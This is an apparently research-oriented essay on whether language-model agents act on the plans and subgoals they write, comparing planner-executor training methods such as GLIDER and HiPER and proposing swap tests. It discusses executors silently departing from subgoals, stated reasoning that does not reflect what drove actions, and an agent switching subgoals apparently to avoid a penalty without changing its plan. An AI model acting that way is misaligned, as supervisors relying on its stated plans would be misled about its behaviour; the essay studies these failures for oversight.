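# Do Language-Model Agents Act on the Plans They State?

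## Planners, executors and what it means for actions to match a plan

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model (a neural network that has learned to continue text) repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until the task ends. It may act on a website, in a software repository or in a simulated house. Many agents also write a plan before they act, listing the steps to take. People who build or supervise agents read these plans to learn what an agent is about to do and, afterwards, why it did it. Whether plans are reliable for these purposes depends on several separate questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

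### The agent loop

*ReAct* (Yao et al., 2022) described the loop that many later agents use. At step *t*, the agent has a context, c_t, made up of its past actions and all observations up to the latest one, o_t. A policy, π(a_t | c_t), gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. An agent without reasoning picks only from A, the set of actions the environment accepts. *ReAct* enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. When the model picks a piece of text from L, called a thought, it has no effect on the environment and produces no observation. The thought is added to the context from which the model chooses its next action.

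A thought can influence behaviour only by being in the context when the model picks a later action. It may change that choice a great deal or not at all. The full record of text, actions and observations on one task is called a trajectory, and the thought appears in it with the same wording whether or not it affected the choice.

Yao and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a text game of household chores built on a robot simulator. The player types commands such as "go to fridge 1" and reads short descriptions of what is there. Yao and colleagues gave PaLM-540B, a Google language model, two worked examples for each type of task and did no further training. With their best set of examples, the model solved 71% of 134 unseen games. When they removed the thoughts from the examples and left only the actions, its best result was 45%. An action-only agent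 like this, which chooses one action at a time with no separate plan or subgoal, is called a flat agent.

### Planner and executor

A subgoal is an intermediate aim within a plan, such as "find the mug". The planner is whatever writes the plan or the current subgoal, and the executor is whatever chooses the actions meant to carry it out. The planner and executor can be two models or two parts of one model's output.

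*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses separate planner and executor models for web browsing. Given the request to follow the top contributor of a GitHub project, the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. The executor receives the plan and the page's HTML and turns the first step into a click on a particular link. After every executor step, the planner writes a new plan for what remains. Replanning means openly replacing the remaining plan before acting on the new one, as happens here. Erdogan and colleagues split the work because, they argue, a single model loses track of its objective when it has to handle both strategy and clicks. Some household robot systems use similar arrangements. In *HELP* (2025), one language model breaks a chore into sub-tasks and another converts each sub-task into robot actions,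 while *When Robots Do the Chores* (2026) puts two planning levels above the executor.

In the one-model form, the same model writes a subgoal and then an action. A ReAct agent does this whenever one of its thoughts sets the next subgoal. Yao and colleagues also tested a stricter version, in which the worked examples repeat the current subgoal ("First I need to find a lettuce") before nearly every action. With the best examples, this version scored 53%, compared with 71% for ordinary ReAct. The model often misjudged when it had finished a subgoal or which one should come next.

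The executor's input matters more here than the number of models. If a separate executor receives only the words "find a cup", it depends on the planner to tell it that the cup belongs in a cabinet. A single model has the original task in its context alongside its own subgoal, so it can work from the task and ignore the subgoal. A separate executor that also receives the task can do the same. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) builds its comparison around this freedom. In one condition, an ordinary ReAct executor received a plan as extra text, with nothing to make it take the steps in order. In another, a program read the declared plan type and ran the steps accordingly, so the software enforced the structure.

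### Three questions about one cup

In one standard type of ALFWorld task, the agent has to find an object, wash it in a sink and put it in a designated place. Given the task "clean a cup and put it in a cabinet", an agent might plan to find a cup, clean it at the sink and put it in a cabinet. It might then go to the countertop, take cup 1, go to the sink, clean the cup, go to cabinet 1, open it and put the cup inside.

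**Plan adherence** is whether an agent's actions carry out its plan. In the example, they do. Judging adherence requires only comparing the plan with the trajectory. The quality of the plan doesn't matter, so an agent that carries out a foolish plan still adheres to it. A deviation is an action or omission that does not fit the plan in force at that moment. If a system replans after every step, the relevant plan is always the latest one.

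Even this question needs some care. Oota and colleagues measure how many of the declared steps the agent completed, and separately whether it took them in the declared order. Their order check tolerates extra actions between steps. An agent that opens two drawers on its way to the sink passes, and one that puts the cup away unwashed fails. By the same rule, an agent that puts the cup away dirty, takes it out again, washes it and returns it would pass too. (They call the order measure "plan-order faithfulness". It is a kind of adherence, and has little to do with faithfulness in the sense below.)

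An agent's actions depend on its plan if a different plan would have led to different actions. A single trajectory can't show this, because it doesn't include what the agent would have done with another plan. In a swap test, the experimenter replaces the plan, the subgoal or the reasoning with another and checks whether the actions change to match. For example, the experimenter might replace "find a cup" with "look for a cup in the fridge first" and see where the agent goes. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so two runs on the same plan can differ, and a convincing test needs repeated runs of each version.

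Yao and colleagues report a small case of this kind. A ReAct agent was failing an ALFWorld task after writing a thought that contained an invented fact. When a person deleted the invented sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the agent's behaviour changed sharply and it completed the task. This is decent evidence of dependence in one trajectory, but weak evidence of how common dependence is. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) gives some reason for caution. It concludes that ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld comes from how closely the worked examples resemble the test task, not from interleaving reasoning with action or from the content of the reasoning. Both results can be true, since the first concerns the actions in a single run and the second concerns overall performance.

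A simpler comparison removes the plan. *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* (2025) describes running an expert and a novice executor on each task with and without a plan, discarding any plan that made either perform worse, and training a planner on the rest. This comparison shows whether a plan hurts performance, but it would miss the effect of a plan that sent the agent around the kitchen by a different route to the same result.

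Depending on a plan is not always good for an executor, either. In the web tasks of *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), executors sometimes failed because a very detailed plan made them search for exact words or sections when a looser approach would have worked.

A plan or piece of reasoning is faithful if it states what determined the action. Suppose an agent writes, "I'll use cabinet 3, because cups usually go there", and then uses cabinet 3. If someone changes the plan to say cabinet 5 and the agent goes to cabinet 5, the action depends on the text. But the model may have written "cabinet 3" because a worked example in its prompt used cabinet 3, and the remark about where cups usually go may have played no part. The plan would then predict the action correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Yao and colleagues say that one advantage of ReAct is that people can inspect the reasoning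 to understand the basis of the model's decisions. That advantage depends on the reasoning being faithful, which their success rates do not test.

An agent can follow its plan at every step even though the plan has no effect on its actions. In the simplest case, the task statement asks for a clean cup, and perhaps the prompt contains a solved example in which someone washes a plate. The agent would then take exactly the same actions if the plan were deleted, so a supervisor would be wrong to credit the plan with the washing.

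Something similar appears in the ReAct prompts. Yao and colleagues print two versions of a worked example in which the task is to put a clean lettuce on the dining table. One version opens with a plan (find and take a lettuce, clean it at the sink, put it on the table) and the other omits it. The eight actions are identical in both because the researchers took an existing trajectory and added thoughts to fit it. A good match between plan and actions is therefore weak evidence about what produced the actions. A model that imitates the example may still use its own thoughts, and the edited trajectory above suggests that it sometimes does.

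An agent can also deviate from a plan that influenced its actions. If the plan for the cup starts with "take the cup from countertop 1" and the countertop turns out to be empty, a sensible agent looks elsewhere, but the plan still determined where it looked first.

### The vocabulary of training

Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, while prompting only adds instructions and examples to its context. An agent that has only been prompted may treat a subgoal quite differently from one trained on thousands of plans, so it matters which kind of agent an experiment used.

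Supervised fine-tuning adjusts an existing model's parameters to make it more likely to produce the desired output for each recorded input. Erdogan and colleagues trained both their planner and their executor this way. The planner's examples pair a user's request with a plan, and the executor's pair a plan step and a web page with the right action. Such data hardly existed, so they had a language model read successful trajectories, write a plan for each, and note which actions belonged to which step. These plans were therefore written after the actions. On WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks, adding a planner without fine-tuning had raised success from 9.85% to 14.21%, and their final system reached 57.58%.

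Researchers often use the term "imitation learning" for training on an expert's recorded actions. Shridhar and colleagues trained their ALFWorld agent to imitate expert demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs no recorded answer. The agent acts, and a scoring rule gives it a number, the reward, for what happened. The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory:

G = r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T

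where T is the number of steps. (Many methods also give later rewards less weight.) Training adjusts the parameters so that the expected return goes up, which in practice means making the choices that led to high returns more likely. ALFWorld's reward is sparse, as *Multi²* (2026) notes: success depends on completing the whole instruction. If the reward is 1 for a clean cup in the cabinet and 0 for everything before that, the return is 1 for any run that gets there, however it got there.

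In hierarchical training, planning and acting are separate decisions, each with its own data or learning signal. *From Words to Actions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this with two levels of reinforcement learning. The planner's actions are subgoals stated in words, and its reward depends on the task the human assigned. The executor chooses physical actions, and its reward depends on the subgoal it received. Not all real systems separate the two rewards this clearly, and training does less to make an executor follow its subgoal when its reward doesn't depend on that subgoal.

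### Why task success settles none of this

Most benchmarks report the share of tasks that an agent completes. *NeSyPr* (2025) reproduces the formal goal for one ALFWorld cleaning task, which requires a clean spatula to be on a dining table. The goal includes no plan or order of events. Shridhar and colleagues also report partial credit, which still depends only on the final state. An agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop when the task calls for a hot one scores a third.

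Task success is therefore weak evidence that an agent followed its plan. An agent can abandon its plan, find a cup by chance and finish the task, or follow every step of a plan that omits the washing and fail. Oota and colleagues argue that, in their own field's evaluations, a final score cannot distinguish a bad plan from a good plan badly executed, and that a success may reflect memorisation or chance. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) responds to a similar complaint by checking each subgoal as well as the final result. This locates failures much better, but it does not show whether the executor reached a subgoal because of the instructions it received.

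Comparing success rates with and without a plan also does not show whether an agent's actions depend on the plan. In Oota and colleagues' ALFWorld runs, the model Qwen3.6-35B succeeded on 53.5% of tasks as a flat agent and 54.0% when it had a plan as extra text. The plans may have changed nothing, or they may have changed many runs and helped about as often as they hurt. Only a comparison of the actions themselves could distinguish these possibilities.

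On faithfulness, Yao and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen ReAct runs with correct answers on a question-answering benchmark and found invented facts or reasoning in three of them (6%). For a model that reasoned without looking anything up, the figure was 14%. The samples are small, and an invented fact may still have driven the answer, but in those cases a correct answer did not mean the reasoning was sound.

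Training has the same problem whenever task success is the only reward. Reinforcement learning then gives equal credit to an agent that followed its plan and one that ignored it, as long as the cup ends up clean and in the cabinet.

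## What training rewards when an executor is given subgoals in words

Researchers mostly train executors by fine-tuning them on recorded pairs of subgoal and action, rewarding them for completing the subgoal, or rewarding them only when the whole task succeeds. These methods differ most when the subgoal is wrong, because a good subgoal and the task usually call for the same action, which all three methods favour.

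### Copying recorded actions

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example contains a subgoal g, an observation o and the action a that came next in the recording. Training lowers the loss

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | g, o) ]

where θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over the dataset. The loss falls whenever the model gives the recorded action a higher probability, whichever part of the input it used to do so. If agents holding a dirty cup always went to the sink next, the model can predict the trip from the cup alone and ignore the words "clean the cup". It needs the subgoal only where the scene leaves the next action open.

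Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this design in *EPO*. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama2-7B for ALFRED, a simulated house in which an agent follows written instructions using camera images. One copy, the planner, turns each instruction into subgoals of a fixed form, an action type and a target. For example, one instruction asks the agent to pick up the dog from the desk, but the room contains only a statue that looks like a dog. The planner wrote "Moveto desk" and "Pickup statue". Another copy, the executor, takes as its basic input the current subgoal and the actions it has already taken towards it. It then writes the next action or a marker that ends the subgoal.

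With an executor trained only to imitate past actions, the agent completed 29.1% of validation tasks in unfamiliar rooms, against 53.8% with a hand-written program working from the same planner. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a pen in a closed drawer, which the agent has to open before picking up the pen. Most "pickup" examples in the training data involve no opening, so the executor skips that step. Success rose to 51.2% once the executor's input also included feedback from the environment, such as which objects a vision model had detected and whether an attempted interaction had worked.

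Zhao and colleagues then added a signal that depends on the subgoal. A separate reward model takes the feedback, the executor's input and a proposed action, and estimates how well the action fits. They trained it to give high scores to the actions in the annotated data and low scores to randomly chosen wrong actions. When the executor learned to prefer higher-scoring actions, success reached 55.4%. The score measures agreement with what a demonstrator did under that subgoal, which is a reasonable stand-in for following the subgoal if the demonstrators followed theirs.

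Erdogan and colleagues made the pairs for their web agent by working backwards from successful trajectories. They rejected the more obvious method, asking a strong language model for a plan for each request, because a model with no access to the website tends to write plans that don't match how the site works.

Every step in this kind of data should agree with its actions, because a language model wrote the step to describe them. The data seems good for teaching an executor which click "Navigate to the Contributors section" calls for, but it contains few if any examples of a step that is wrong or impossible. Erdogan and colleagues do expect such steps in use. They warn that if a search returns nothing, an executor with a fixed plan may blindly carry on with it, and they rely on constant replanning to replace bad steps quickly. The plan filter in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish* also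 works on the planner's side, fitting the plans to the executors without changing how the executors treat a plan.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, deliberately add mistakes to the training data. In one of their methods, a teacher model divides recorded ReAct trajectories into subgoals without changing the actions. Around the poorer actions, the teacher invents an error in the subgoal or in the planner's or executor's reading of the scene, then writes the feedback and the correction. The model is fine-tuned to produce only the valid replies, with the errors left in the context. It therefore sees examples of a planner and executor recovering from a bad subgoal, but it is still learning to reproduce examples, and the loss does not measure whether the subgoal affected the action.

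### Rewarding a completed subgoal

Reinforcement learning allows a reward that depends directly on the subgoal. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, built a system called GLIDER around this idea. One language model plays both roles, and a short prompt sets the role for each call. Every c steps the planner reads the task description d and the current observation o_t and writes a subgoal. In between, the executor reads the subgoal and the latest observation:

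g_t ~ π_high(· | d, o_t)

a_t ~ π_low(· | g_t, o_t)

The symbol ~ means that the model samples its output from that distribution. The number c can vary, since harder subgoals take more actions. The planner's reward for a subgoal is the sum of the environment's rewards over those c steps. The executor's reward is 1 if it completes the subgoal and 0 if it doesn't.

Hu and colleagues say that the completion signal is easy to read from the observations, with no manual design. This is plausible for a subgoal like "Navigate to kitchen", because the game's text names the room the agent has entered. Deciding whether "Prepare tools for measuring temperature and boiling" is complete seems to need a judgement like the one requested by a prompt in their appendix, which gives a language model the subgoal, the first observation, the actions and the final observation, and asks for "True" or "False". Any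 mistakes the model makes then carry over into what the executor learns.

One run printed in the paper shows how far the subgoal reward and the environment's reward can diverge. The agent has to boil apple juice in ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments that gives partial credit for progress. Given the subgoal "Prepare tools…", the agent picks up a thermometer and a metal pot, earning 1 for the subgoal and nothing from the environment. The next subgoal is "Find apple juice and focus on it". The agent opens the cupboard, doesn't find the juice and earns 0. The planner repeats the subgoal, the agent opens the fridge, and this time it earns 1 for the subgoal and 0.67 from the environment. For "Heat apple juice with stove", the agent puts the juice on the stove, but the stove is broken, so it earns 0 for the subgoal and 0.02 from the environment.

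GLIDER's training starts with imitation. GPT-4 divided expert demonstrations into subgoals, and the model learned both roles from them using the loss above, plus a term that keeps its outputs short. The model then trains by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded trajectories without collecting new ones. This stage reuses the imitation loss but weights each recorded output by exp(A/λ), where λ is a constant and A is the output's advantage, the return expected after choosing it minus the return expected in that situation before choosing. For the executor, the situation includes the subgoal and the return counts completion of that subgoal, so an action gets more weight when it helps to complete the subgoal in the input.

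With Llama-3-8B as the base model, GLIDER scored 68.3 on ScienceWorld tasks outside its training distribution, while the same two training stages without a hierarchy scored 53.9. Imitation alone scored 50.2 with the hierarchy and 41.9 without it. The hierarchy helped, but the two-stage comparison removes both the subgoals and the completion reward, so it does not show how much each contributed. Hu and colleagues report only task scores here, with no swap test on the subgoals.

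A completion reward also does not depend on how the agent completes the subgoal. For "Find apple juice and focus on it", the agent gets the same reward whether it tries the fridge first or last, except that a slow search may run out of steps. The reward therefore favours reaching the result named in the subgoal, and a supervisor who cares about the method would have to write it into the subgoal.

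### Rewarding only the finished task

*HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model jointly as planner and executor, without any reward for completing subgoals. On each turn the model writes three fields: the word SWITCH or KEEP, the current subgoal, and one action. If it writes KEEP, it has to copy the old subgoal exactly. If it writes SWITCH, it writes a new subgoal, which under the prompt's instructions should take a few actions and should not be the entire task.

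The probability of a turn's output is a product of three factors:

π(q_t, g_t, a_t | s_t, g_{t−1}) = π(q_t | s_t, g_{t−1}) × π(g_t | s_t)^{q_t} × π(a_t | s_t, g_t)

Here s_t is the state, g_t is the subgoal, and q_t is 1 for SWITCH and 0 for KEEP. Peng and colleagues write o for the subgoal, from "option", the usual term in hierarchical reinforcement learning. When q_t is 0, the middle factor equals 1, because copying the old subgoal involves no choice.

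Training follows the gradient of the expected return, J, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises J fastest. Because the policy has three factors, the gradient has three parts:

∇J = E[ Σ_t ( ∇log π(q_t | s_t, g_{t−1}) · A_switch + q_t · ∇log π(g_t | s_t) · A_high + ∇log π(a_t | s_t, g_t) · A_low ) ]

Each ∇log term is the change that would make one choice more likely: the switch decision, the subgoal or the action. The advantage next to it sets the size and sign of that change. A positive advantage makes the choice more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. For the action,

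A_low = Q(s, g, a) − V(s, g)

Q(s, g, a) is the average return after the agent takes action a in state s under subgoal g, and V(s, g) is the average return in that state under that subgoal before the agent picks an action. The return, G_t, is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onwards. The other two advantages use the same G_t.

The subgoal appears in A_low only as part of the circumstances in which the action is taken. No term measures whether action a serves subgoal g. If two actions lead to the same expected return, they get the same advantage, even if one carries out the subgoal and the other contradicts it.

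HiPER's method of estimating the advantages doesn't add such a check. It uses a critic, a second model that learns to predict returns. For each action, the basic quantity is

r_t + γ · V_next − V_low(s_t, g)

where r_t is the reward on that step and γ is a discount factor. While a subgoal lasts, V_next comes from a critic output that reads both the state and the subgoal. For the last action before a switch, it comes from another output that reads only the state. By then the old subgoal is gone, so the estimate depends on how promising the new state is for the task. Whether the agent finished the subgoal has no separate effect. Peng and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased when the critics are exact, and that, under simplifying assumptions, its action advantages vary no more than those of a flat estimator. Both results concern how efficiently the agent learns from the reward it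 has.

That reward consists of 10 for success, a 0.1 penalty on any turn where the agent's output breaks the required format, and a small penalty on every turn where the agent writes KEEP. The KEEP penalty is meant to stop the agent from holding one subgoal for the whole run. No part of the reward depends on whether the action matches the words of the subgoal.

### HiPER's results and its switches

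HiPER does very well on the usual measure, task success. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, it reached 97.4% success on ALFWorld and 83.3% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, reached 90.8% and 75.2%. HiPER also learned faster, passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for two standard flat methods.

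Peng and colleagues checked how much of this came from the output format alone. They took a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained it with several flat methods, once with a ReAct prompt and once with HiPER's Plan-Execute prompt. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method with a critic. GRPO compares groups of attempts at the same task, and GiGPO extends this to individual steps. The ALFWorld success rates were:

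| Training method | ReAct prompt | Plan-Execute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | not applicable | 95.3% |

Writing a subgoal before each action hurt the untrained model's performance, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to follow instructions. After training, the format raised PPO's score by 13 points and GiGPO's by about 4, but slightly lowered GRPO's. So a flat learning method can benefit considerably from writing subgoals, even with no special credit for planning.

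HiPER leads PPO with the same prompt by 14 points, and the KEEP penalty seems to matter a lot to that lead. Without the penalty, HiPER with the 1.5B model reached 76.6%, below PPO's 81.3%. With a penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 it stayed above 90%, and 0.3 was best. The paper gives no spread for the run without a penalty, so the shortfall against PPO could be noise. Still, it is hard to attribute the whole lead to the two-level advantages.

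On ALFWorld, the agent also switched subgoals increasingly often early in training. The switching rate and the number of turns spent on each subgoal then levelled off, as the agent learned to hold a subgoal for several steps. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that useful planning can emerge from outcome-only rewards, and they call the learned subgoals interpretable. But the KEEP penalty is itself a reward on the switching decision. At 0.3 a turn, seven KEEPs subtract 2.1, about a fifth of the reward for success.

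In one of HiPER's sample runs, the task is to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet, and the agent chooses a subgoal three times in ten turns. The first is "find and cool a cup", which it drops after picking up a cup but before cooling it. The second is "cool the cup and put it in a cabinet", which it drops once the cup is cool. The agent then goes on to put the cup in the cabinet. GLIDER's completion reward would presumably have been 0 for both unfinished subgoals, but HiPER's reward doesn't penalize leaving them unfinished. In another run, where the task is to clean a knife, the agent finishes each subgoal before moving on, and the training signal doesn't distinguish the two habits.

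In the WebShop run, the request is for a men's dress shirt in bright aqua, with several other requirements, and the first subgoal repeats nearly all of it. The agent opens the page of a Nautica pocket T-shirt and then writes SWITCH, but the new subgoal contains the same requirements, including "dress shirts", with "bright aqua" moved to the front. Peng and colleagues describe this as revising the subgoal to prioritise the colour. The switch also avoids the KEEP penalty without changing the plan, though one run can't show that the penalty caused it. The agent then chooses the colour and size and buys the T-shirt.

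### A mug in the fridge

Suppose the mug is in the fridge, but the subgoal is "open the cabinet", and the executor opens each door with probability 0.5. If the reward is for task success, opening the fridge returns 1 and opening the cabinet returns 0 because the run fails. The average return before choosing, V, is 0.5, so the advantage of opening the fridge is 1 − 0.5 = +0.5. Rewarding subgoal completion instead reverses the returns. A designer can also mix the two rewards, with weight w on the subgoal and 1 − w on the task.

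| Reward | Return, fridge | Return, cabinet | Advantage, fridge | Advantage, cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Subgoal only | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Mixed | 1 − w | w | 0.5 − w | w − 0.5 |

Training on task reward reinforces opening the fridge, which departs from the subgoal. Subgoal reward instead reinforces opening the cabinet as instructed, so the agent doesn't get the mug. Under subgoal reward, with GLIDER's weighting and its λ of 0.99, opening the cabinet would count about 2.7 times as much as opening the fridge. With the mixed reward, if the executor opens the fridge with probability p, the advantage of opening the cabinet is p(2w − 1), where w is the weight on subgoal reward. Training therefore reinforces following the subgoal only when w is greater than 0.5, whatever the starting probabilities.

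The threshold depends on how much damage the bad subgoal does. If the agent can open the cabinet, see that it is empty and still get the mug one step later, obeying only delays the task by a step. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the task return after opening the cabinet is 0.99, instead of the 0 it would be if the task failed, and obeying earns more total reward once w is above about 0.01. So a small subgoal reward should be enough to make an executor follow harmless bad subgoals. Getting it to follow one that ruins the task takes a much larger reward, and most designers would not want that anyway.

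The table also leaves out the planner, which is learning at the same time. Perhaps a system like HiPER would stop writing bad subgoals, so the conflict would rarely come up. But the planner can learn this only if the executor tends to follow its subgoals. Suppose the task requires opening the fridge, and the planner writes "open the fridge" or "open the cabinet" equally often. The executor does what the subgoal asks with probability p and otherwise opens the other one. The first subgoal then succeeds with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p, so the advantage of writing "open the fridge" is p − 0.5. At p = 0.9 this is +0.4, which gives the planner a strong signal. At p = 0.5 it is zero, because the subgoal has no effect on the outcome.

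Meanwhile, the executor's own updates make it more likely to open the fridge under either subgoal. Once it opens the fridge regardless, the planner's reward no longer depends on which subgoal it states. Whether the planner improves before then probably depends a lot on the starting model. A pretrained language model presumably has some tendency to act on text it has just written. HiPER's training objective also includes a term meant to keep the model near a reference model, which may slow the loss of that tendency. If the model does lose it, nothing in the task reward then stops the words used between planner and executor from losing their ordinary meaning, a change called semantic drift. Some designers freeze the executor during planner training, which at least keeps its responses to subgoals fixed.

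### What the executor can see

In the mug example, the executor could learn to open the fridge against the subgoal only because its input contained a clue that the fridge was the right place to look. Without such a clue, task reward has a different effect.

Suppose half the tasks ask for a mug, which is in the fridge, and half ask for a plate, which is in the cabinet. The planner reads the task and names the right door 90% of the time. The executor sees only two closed doors and the subgoal. It succeeds in 90% of runs if it follows the subgoal and in 50% if it ignores it. If the executor is at first equally likely to open either door, the average advantage of following the subgoal is therefore +0.4. Task reward alone then trains the executor to follow its subgoals, because they are its only information about the task.

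If the executor can also read the task, it can learn where mugs and plates are and open the right door every time. In the 10% of runs where the subgoal is wrong, task reward then favours ignoring it. After enough training, the executor may open the right door whatever the subgoal is. It would still open the door named in the subgoal in 90% of runs, because the planner is right that often. Plan adherence would therefore look high, even though swapping the subgoal would not change the executor's actions.

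GLIDER and EPO restrict what the executor sees. GLIDER's executor prompt contains the subgoal and the observation, and EPO's contains the subgoal, past actions and feedback. HiPER's contains the overall task, the recent history, the current subgoal and the list of allowed actions. HiPER's planner and executor also share all their parameters, so the executor could work out most of what the subgoal contains for itself. Writing the subgoal down may still help the model, much as thoughts help a ReAct agent, and the gains from the Plan-Execute prompt suggest that it does. But HiPER's executor needs the subgoal much less than GLIDER's does.

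An executor that isn't told the task cannot notice when the planner is wrong, which happens in 10% of runs in the example. It is also easy to reveal the task by accident. ALFWorld prints the task at the end of its first observation, so an executor that receives the raw observation also receives the task. A subgoal that restates most of the request, like the first one in the WebShop run, reveals the task even if the prompt omits it.

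A planner and an executor may interpret the same observation differently. Li and colleagues tested this on grid puzzles by prompting both models to report the facts of the scene in a fixed format, then comparing the reports. Two copies of GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, disagreed about the same observation in 41.6% of handovers. In one failed run, the executor misread a box as one column too far to the right, pushed right twice and got stuck. It may have been trying to follow the subgoal exactly. Among runs where a language-model judge found that the executor had pursued every subgoal, 82.9% still contained at least one such disagreement. A reward for following the subgoal would not obviously correct this, since the executor's error is about the scene.

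They also tested what an executor does with a subgoal that is impossible in the current state. The sensible choice is to hand control back to the planner. GPT-5.6-sol did so in its first response 0.4% of the time, and 94.5% of the time when the prompt included relevant facts about the scene, supplied by another model. With made-up facts in the same format, the rate was 0.1%, so the format doesn't explain the change. The right information was enough to change how these executors treated an impossible subgoal, even without special training for the role.

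Whether training would preserve this behaviour depends on the reward. In the example of the mug and the cabinet, suppose the executor can use one turn to hand the subgoal back, after which the planner names the fridge. The executor earns nothing for this under a completion reward for the original subgoal. Under task reward it earns 0.99, but it would earn 1 by opening the fridge without comment, so training on task reward alone gives it a slight incentive to depart from the subgoal silently. HiPER's format removes the delay, because the model can write SWITCH, a corrected subgoal and the new action in a single turn. Because of the KEEP penalty, doing this also earns more than keeping the old subgoal and ignoring it. But the agent gets the same advantage from writing any new subgoal, even one unrelated to its next action.

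## Whether trained executors act on their subgoals, and whether the words keep their meaning

In principle, then, an executor can learn to ignore its subgoals without losing any reward. Researchers have mostly studied what real executors do by looking at where hierarchical agents fail. Two such studies attributed most failures to the executor.

### Where hierarchical agents fail

*Multi²* trains its planner and executor separately. Both start from the same pretrained language model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of extra parameters that are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed. The planner learns to imitate expert subgoals. The executor learns from recorded actions by offline reinforcement learning, then practises in the environment while the planner is left unchanged. The executor's prompt contains the current subgoal and the observation. In the paper's ALFWorld example,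 the observation ends before the sentence that states the task, so this executor seems to need its subgoals about as much as GLIDER's does.

The system solved 56% to 61% of ALFWorld tasks of types seen in training and 49% to 56% of tasks of held-out types, depending on the base model. The researchers traced 2 of 54 failed episodes on the types seen in training (3.7%) and 4 of 68 on held-out types (5.9%) to a wrong or poor subgoal. They conclude that most failures came from execution.

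Their training results support the same conclusion. When they kept an imitation-trained planner but trained the executor with reinforcement learning instead of imitation, ALFWorld success rose from 49.6% to 57.9% on familiar task types and from 42.4% to 56.4% on held-out ones. These results are probably better evidence than the tally, since the researchers give no rule for deciding when a subgoal was to blame.

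Another weakness of the tally is that a bad subgoal can ruin a run only if the executor acts on it. If an executor ignored its subgoals, none of its failures would be due to bad ones, and the planner would look perfect. The tally also leaves out successful episodes, including any in which the executor succeeded by ignoring a bad subgoal. This executor sees little besides its subgoals, so a good planner is the likelier explanation for the low numbers, but the tally alone isn't enough to confirm this.

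To test the executor separately from the planner, Aghzal and colleagues supplied the plans themselves. They used 104 tasks on live websites, for which experts had already marked the essential intermediate steps. A language model turned these steps into written plans averaging about three subgoals, and the researchers corrected the plans by hand. The executor was gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, which they prompted but did not train. After each attempt, a language model judged whether the executor had achieved the subgoal.

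The executor completed every subgoal in 38.5% of the plans and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks. With the same plans, claude-haiku-4.5 succeeded on 29.2% and gemini-flash-2.5 on 17.3%. Plan completion is a strict measure, because a plan with one missed subgoal counts as incomplete. If an executor had a 73% chance of completing each subgoal, independent of the others, it would complete only 39% of plans with three subgoals.

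Many of the recorded errors look like attempts that went wrong. Of gpt-5-nano's actions, 34.2% changed nothing on the page, and 32% of its direct jumps to a web address led to pages that didn't exist. In 10.4% of failures, it repeated the same action more than three times. The 16.7% of actions that took place outside the required website are harder to classify. For example, a web search sometimes led the executor to look up the information somewhere else. Aghzal and colleagues describe this as a fallback when the executor is stuck, but the executor could also be working on the task without regard to the subgoal.

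A subgoal counts as incomplete whether the executor tried and failed, for example by clicking a dead link while looking for the price filter, or ignored the subgoal and never looked for the filter. Completion also doesn't show whether the executor used everything in the subgoal. In the ALFWorld example from *Multi²*, the subgoal is to retrieve a credit card that is "likely on drawer, but maybe elsewhere". The executor visits the side table and the shelf before it finds the card in the drawers, so the advice about where to look has no visible effect.

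### Changing the command and keeping the scene

A swap test would separate these cases, but nobody appears to have published one on a separately trained executor in a text environment.

A swap test would not be hard to run. In *SCOPE*, Lu, Seshadri and Suleman (2025) trained a planner and an executor for TextCraft, a text-only game based on Minecraft in which the player collects and combines items. A language model wrote one program that cuts recorded games into subgoals and another that checks whether the player has reached a given subgoal. The executor, a small network, first imitated the recordings and then practised in a learned simulation of the game. Training reinforced only the attempts that reached the subgoal, with more weight on the shorter ones. The checking program could score a swap test by showing whether the executor reaches the substituted subgoal or the one the recording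 would have led to.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) provides the closest evidence from text. It examines the point at which a model chooses its next subgoal from a task description in its prompt. The experimenters took the internal representation of that description, as read by a few attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text), and replaced it with the representation of a different task. The model then carried out the other task's next subgoal about 94% of the time, even when the two tasks were in different programming languages. So what a model does next can depend strongly on its representation of the goal. But the experimenters edited the representation rather than the words, and the model was not an executor given subgoals by a planner.

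Robotics has much better data. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces motor commands. It usually learns by imitating recorded demonstrations, with the same kind of loss as an executor that copies recorded actions. World-action models also learn to predict what the camera will show next. Either can serve as an executor, although in these tests a person, not a planner, supplied the instruction.

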